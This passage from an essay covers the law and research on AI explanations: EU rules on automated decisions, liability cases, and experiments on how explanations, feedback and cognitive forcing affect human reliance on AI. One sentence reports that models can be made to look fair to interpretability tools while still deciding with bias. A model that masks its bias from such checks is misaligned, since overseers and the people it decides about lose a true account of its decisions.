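The European Union regulates explanations through two main laws. One, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

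Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. If that person actually makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Approving whatever the system recommends is not enough to avoid it, but it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether the person decided or only approved.

The EU's Court of Justice made this route harder to use in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the agency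 wouldn't owe her one and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score. The ruling moves the duty to explain from the employee who applied the score towards the organisation that built it.

In February 2025, the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Unlike in *Loomis*, a company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority,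 which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider (roughly, the developer) from the deployer (the organisation or professional using the system).

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the data | Decision subject | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
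| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Overseers and decision subjects | Overseers with competence, training and authority; notice to people that the system is in use |
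| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Decision subject | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of the risk of overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI's output, but only for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. AI in medical devices falls under a separate part of the Act, so a patient whose doctor relied on such a device to diagnose melanoma would generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

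These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three articles but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before December 2027.

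None of these rules transfers liability to the person who receives an explanation. An organisation that breaks the GDPR owes compensation for any resulting damage, and the employee who clicked "refuse" usually isn't the responsible party. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, but a self-employed doctor can be a deployer and would then have a deployer's duties herself.

The indirect effect is harder to predict. Negligence mostly falls under national law, and courts commonly ask what a reasonable person would have done with the same information. An explanation adds to that information. A lawyer could argue that the doctor saw the grounds for the diagnosis and should have noticed that they were weak, and the training required by Article 26 would support this argument. The doctor's lawyer could reply that an apparently sound explanation made it reasonable to accept the diagnosis.

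Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, limits how far blame for physical injuries can shift away from the developer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, that mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A developer therefore couldn't avoid paying a patient by showing that the doctor should have caught the error, though it might try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

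### Contesting a decision and proving fault

The strongest reason to require explanations is that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know how it was made. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged their employer's use of a secret algorithm to rate them from their pupils' test results. Neither the teachers nor the school district could check the scores, and the teachers claimed that this denied them a fair procedure. A federal judge ruled that the claim could go to trial, and the district settled. Wisconsin's court had accepted such secrecy a year earlier, but in Houston it weakened the district's case.

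An explanation can also help show who is at fault. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, observers blamed developers and users more when an AI's explanation contained a discriminatory reason. A rejected applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score can ask for an investigation, and she may find others from her area with the same complaint. Even an explanation that clears the organisation is useful if it's true, because it saves the applicant from a lawsuit she would lose.

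An explanation's value as evidence depends largely on whether it describes how the decision was actually made. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* reports that models can be made to look fair in interpretability tools while still making biased decisions. The tool's output would then support the party defending a biased decision. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that explainability often doesn't meet the conditions that would justify requiring it by law. They think post-hoc explanations can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements such as blame, and they prefer readable models.

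Their objection is strongest when a court treats a post-hoc explanation as a record of why something happened. It is weaker against the kind of statement suggested in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, because an expert can test that statement by rerunning the model, provided they have access to the version that made the decision. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if someone discovers the harm a year later.

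Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish explaining an AI's output from justifying its use. A borrower who is refused a loan might accept that the bank has described its model correctly and still object that nobody should be refused because of their postcode. The people who chose to use the model are responsible for answering that objection, and an explanation can help the borrower make it.

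### Cases in which responsibility has shifted

Elish begins with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers. Only the driver was held criminally liable, although Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family.

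The UnitedHealth case is undecided, and the studies with mock jurors measured opinions about invented cases. The predictions about liability sinks and the interpreter's trap may prove right, but nobody has yet documented them with outcomes from real courts. How explanations affect legal responsibility is even less certain, because Vasquez was not reading an AI's reasons when the car hit the pedestrian, and the jurors judged radiologists without knowing whether the AI had given reasons.

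Green's example from Detroit shows that public blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. The police chief later blamed sloppy work by investigators. But Williams sued the city, which settled in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

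## Design choices that decide whether explanations help

Detroit's settlement changed what police may do with a face recognition match, but not the software itself. An organisation can likewise change how its staff use an AI's explanations. It can tell staff afterwards whether they were right, make them wait for the AI's advice, or show them evidence without a verdict. It can also decide in advance who is responsible for which mistake. Each choice has a drawback, usually that it takes more time, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

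### Telling users whether they were right

A dermatologist who gets the biopsy result for each mole can learn when to discount the AI. If its explanations keep citing uneven colour on moles that turn out to be harmless, she will give that feature less weight. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that explanations need this kind of feedback to be useful. An explanation directs attention to a few features, and outcomes show whether those features were a good guide.

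Researchers reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only ten had given participants feedback by telling them the right answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback mattered.

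None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so these estimates come from comparing studies with different tasks, AIs and participants. Only four of the ten studies with feedback included explanations. One of the four was Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which supplied 36 of the 98 results from studies with feedback. Its AI was about as accurate as the participants, which makes complementary performance easier to reach even if nobody learns from the feedback. Even with feedback, its explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence display. Feedback may therefore help teams without making explanations more useful.

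The paper now has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, but its estimates are the same. I think the new title is closer to what the data can support.

Learning from feedback also takes many cases. The median number of cases in the main task was 30. If an AI is right 84% of the time, someone who sees 30 cases will see about five errors, which are very few examples for learning what kinds of case it gets wrong.

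At work, feedback is often late or incomplete. A dermatologist gets biopsy results only for the moles she decides to remove, so she learns about her false alarms much sooner than about the melanomas she missed. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Organisations can train staff on old cases with known outcomes, but the records of those cases have the same gaps.

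### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. One version showed the AI's suggestion only when people asked for it. Another had people give their own answer first and then let them revise it. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

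Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. These are the shares of cases in which people picked out the right ingredient:

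| What participants had | All cases | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Advice and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on those cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. By the formula for team accuracy, the share of correct answers in those cases fell from about 72% to about 67%. Everyone who had AI advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped or whether people only needed the pause.

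Participants in this experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Later papers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike being made to think, which overstates the ratings. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

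Forcing helped people pick out the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work. But when they also had to find the best replacement, only those who enjoyed such work improved significantly.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The tasks may explain the difference, because thinking for longer helps only if there is something to find. Someone who looks at a plate for 30 seconds can see the rice that the AI missed, but nobody can see whether a patient will become violent.

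The same paper describes a test of partial explanations, which give people part of the AI's solution and leave the rest to them. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This is evidence against the idea that people become more careful when they have to do some of the work. A complete solution gives them more to check, as the highlighted path did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes.

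Asking people to answer first may also protect them from reading a persuasive text too early, although Xu and colleagues' evidence for this among physicians was weak. A 30-second wait would take 50 minutes a day from someone who decides 100 cases daily, so an organisation might reserve it for cases in which the AI is unsure or a mistake would be serious.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another option is to leave out the AI's verdict, because it gives people something to accept. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with people who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI assistant they used split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show people any of these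 parts without the others.

The assistant alone was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while unaided people were right about 75.1%. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and people did better. The researchers then compared nine kinds of help with no help, with an average of 72 people in each group. These are some of the results for the 280 sentences:

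| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

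The quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%, and the only kind that improved people's judgements when the assistant was right without making them worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. The opposing cases, a simple form of debate between AIs, had so little effect that people may have ignored them.

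The evidence for the overall gain is moderate (p = .023). Even if none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would produce a result this strong. A follow-up with 264 participants gave more support. The assistant decided the sentences on which it was confident, and people who could see the quotations judged the rest. Combining several people's answers to each of those sentences brought accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%. The same arrangement without quotations reached 89.3%, which was 1.6 points higher than the assistant alone.

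In a later round, when many participants had more practice and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A display that helps new staff may therefore hinder them a few months later.

Strictly speaking, the quotations weren't explanations of the assistant's verdict, because people never saw the verdict. They also suit a task whose answer is on a web page. An AI assessing a photograph of a mole has no passage to quote, although it could still show evidence on both sides.

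In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects that cognitive forcing still gives people an explanation of only the machine's choice. He proposes evaluative AI, which does not need to recommend anything. A doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin could ask what in it supports or counts against melanoma, then ask the same about a harmless mole.

The two main tests of this approach had different results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, though it slightly increased underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant gain when 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them.

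He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
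| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154), and with four cases per person the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The evidence added 10 to 16 seconds per case.

Differences in design may explain the disagreement. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start and asked people to sort houses into three price bands using six features. Kornowicz's last group saw no evidence until they clicked, and only 63% of them opened it in all four rounds. His AI was also only slightly better than unaided participants, so it could give them little help. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, two-sided highlights also did not improve on the confidence display, so the positive result needs replicating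 before clinical software relies on it.

A simpler way to show people alternatives is to give them the AI's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Showing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had got wrong. Wrong advice usually lowers accuracy, so this is an improvement, but it is little evidence that a second option helps people avoid the AI's errors.

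### Explaining what the user is likely to get wrong

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer regardless of what the reader already believes. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one answer over another. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built contrastive explanations around the mistake people were most likely to make.

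Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. The researchers had trained one model on an expert's choices and another on lay people's. Suppose the AI recommends running for someone who wants to lose weight, and the second model predicts that most people would pick Pilates. The program works out where the two differ, and a language model puts the difference into words. The explanation might be that running is better for weight loss because it is cardio and Pilates is not.

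The researchers tested whether people would learn from this. Each of the 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without the AI, then five more alone. After adjusting for scores on the first five, average scores on the last five were 32% for people who had worked without the AI, 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 47% for those who had seen contrastive ones. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (p = 0.02), and decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate.

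Eight points on a five-question test is less than half a question, and participants took the test straight after the practice. Contrasting the AI's answer with a random alternative gave 41%, which was only marginally different from 47%, so it isn't clear how much depends on predicting the user's mistake. The comparison with people who had no AI is weaker still, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% with the AI's help but did not apply this rule to people without it.

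The design also has a weakness when the AI is wrong. In the experiment, the AI's wrong answer was the mistake people were most likely to make, and the explanation compared it with the next most likely mistake. A participant who already leaned towards the wrong answer would have read an argument for it that didn't mention the right answer. Real systems may not make the same mistakes as their users, but when they do, a contrastive explanation can't expose the error.

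A developer can instead tell users where the AI is weak. In an invented example, an AI correctly diagnoses 90% of ordinary moles and 50% of unusual ones, a doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of both, and one mole in five is unusual. The doctor will be right 82% of the time if she always follows the AI, but 86% if she knows about its weakness and uses her own judgement on unusual moles. She doesn't need to know why the AI is less accurate on unusual moles, but she does need to recognise them, and the developer must have measured the weakness and be willing to publish it. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues whose title reports that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task. That is encouraging, although controlling a changing system is very different from diagnosing a mole.

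Similar past cases could convey the same information if they included the AI's mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, all the images had the label that the AI had just predicted, so they could only support the prediction. A more useful display might show the five most similar moles whatever their label, each with the AI's verdict and the biopsy result. If the AI had been wrong about three of the five, the doctor would have a good reason to doubt it. Haag found no clear benefit from example-based explanations, but that is weak evidence about a display like this.

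### Records and duties assigned in advance

None of these designs determines who is responsible for a mistake. In response to their own scapegoat argument, Lima and colleagues propose that people take on specific duties before anything goes wrong. For example, a developer might accept the duty to make sure that a hiring system does not discriminate against women. If an audit later finds that the system favours men, there is a clear reason to blame the developer, and nobody has to work out whether the developer, the manager or the applicant seemed to be in control.

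For this they build on Cobbe and colleagues' *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). Reviewability means keeping enough records, at each stage, for an outsider to examine both a single decision and the process that led to it. The records cover people's choices as well as the model's outputs. For a clinic that uses an AI to assess moles, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the record should show | Who might have the duty |
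|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the clinic wanted an AI, and whether it needed explanations | Clinic managers |
| Model building | Data, test results, and the choice of explanation method and its settings | Developer |
| Deployment | What doctors see, in what order, and how much time and freedom they have to disagree | Clinic managers |
| Investigation | What was on the screen in a given case, which version produced it, and what audits found | Clinic and outside auditor |

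Goethals and colleagues showed that a company can often choose among several accurate explanations of the same refusal, which is why the second row matters. If the developer has to record the method and settings before the first decision, it can't pick a more convenient explanation after a complaint. The third row would have helped in the dispute over nH Predict, where the families and UnitedHealth disagree about how much people, rather than the algorithm, made the decisions.

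Lima and colleagues also recommend that developers first ask whether a system needs explanations at all, and that they prefer readable models where possible. They advise against wording that presents the AI as the decision-maker. They recommend testing explanations on users and on the people subject to the decisions, to find out whether people rely on the explanations too much or come away with a false sense of control.

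These are arguments rather than findings. Lima and colleagues don't test their recommendations, and Cobbe and colleagues describe the benefits as potential. Researchers could test the arguments by giving investigators the file on a harmful decision, with or without the records, and measuring how often the investigators identify the cause built into the case. They could also check whether the records protect the person at the end of the process or add to the evidence against her. A log showing that a doctor had an explanation on screen for four seconds could do either.

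### A test plan for one deployment

Suppose a health authority wants primary care doctors to use an AI that labels photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. The AI correctly labels 80% of the moles these doctors see, and the developer offers a written explanation with each label. The authority needs to know whether the labels help the doctors, and whether the explanations help any further. The figures that follow are invented unless they come from a named study.

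The authority recruits 180 of the doctors who would use the system and randomly assigns 60 to each of three groups. The first group works without advice, the second sees the AI's label and confidence, and the third also sees the explanation. Using real users matters because 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. All the doctors learn how common melanoma is among the photographs. Those with advice also learn how often the AI is right, and they see its advice at the same point in the consultation as they would at work.

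Each doctor judges 50 photographs from a pool of several hundred with biopsy results. The AI gives correct advice on 40 and wrong advice on ten, the same error rate as in practice. The test needs about 390 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how often doctors correct that advice. A group of 60 doctors makes 600 such decisions, but decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the 600 are worth about 410 independent ones, which is just enough.

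The authority then reports the results separately for right and wrong advice:

| Group | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 76% | 62% | 73.2% |
| Label and confidence | 90% | 42% | 80.4% |
| Label, confidence and explanation | 95% | 32% | 82.4% |

The advice accounts for 7.2 of the 9.2 points between the first and last rows, and the explanation for only 2. The overall figures also don't show that doctors with explanations corrected fewer of the AI's errors. The drop was 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so it is unlikely to be chance.

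Experiments show why reliance on right and wrong AI advice should be measured separately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when its predictions were wrong, while overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. A positive overall result can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance, the combined rate of following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

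The authority should decide before the test what result would make it adopt the explanation. In the example, the explanation raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right two-thirds of the time, so the explanation would do harm in a clinic where moles are so difficult that the AI is right less often than that. The authority should also count missed melanomas separately from false alarms and record how long doctors take. A two-point gain in accuracy is a poor reason to use an explanation that saves no time and leads doctors to miss more melanomas.

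Testing every possible explanation on doctors would be expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) suggest using language models as stand-ins for people to rank explanations before a human test, though not to replace it, and always including a control with no explanation. They tried 14 models on adaptations of five earlier human studies. In the study on improving a model, 12 of the 14 tended to rank the explanations as people's results had, but the agreement was clearly better than none for only five. A stand-in can misjudge every explanation and still rank them correctly if its errors are similar for each. But if doctors' results with two explanations differ by only two points, the stand-in can reverse their order when its errors on the two differ by slightly more than that. Most explanations differ by very little, so a model might help to discard a bad one but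 shouldn't be used to choose between two good ones.

The same trial could include the experiment that Berger and colleagues found missing. The authority would tell half the doctors in each group the biopsy result after every photograph, then compare the groups' results on a final set of photographs without feedback. This would require more doctors, since each comparison would include only half as many. The authority should also repeat the main test after some months of use, because practice removed the benefit of the quotations in Jain and colleagues' study.

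The clinic should keep the results in its records because they would matter if a patient later sued. In the example, doctors who saw the explanation corrected only 32% of the AI's errors. A clinic that knew this and used the system anyway could hardly argue that any competent doctor would have noticed the mistake.
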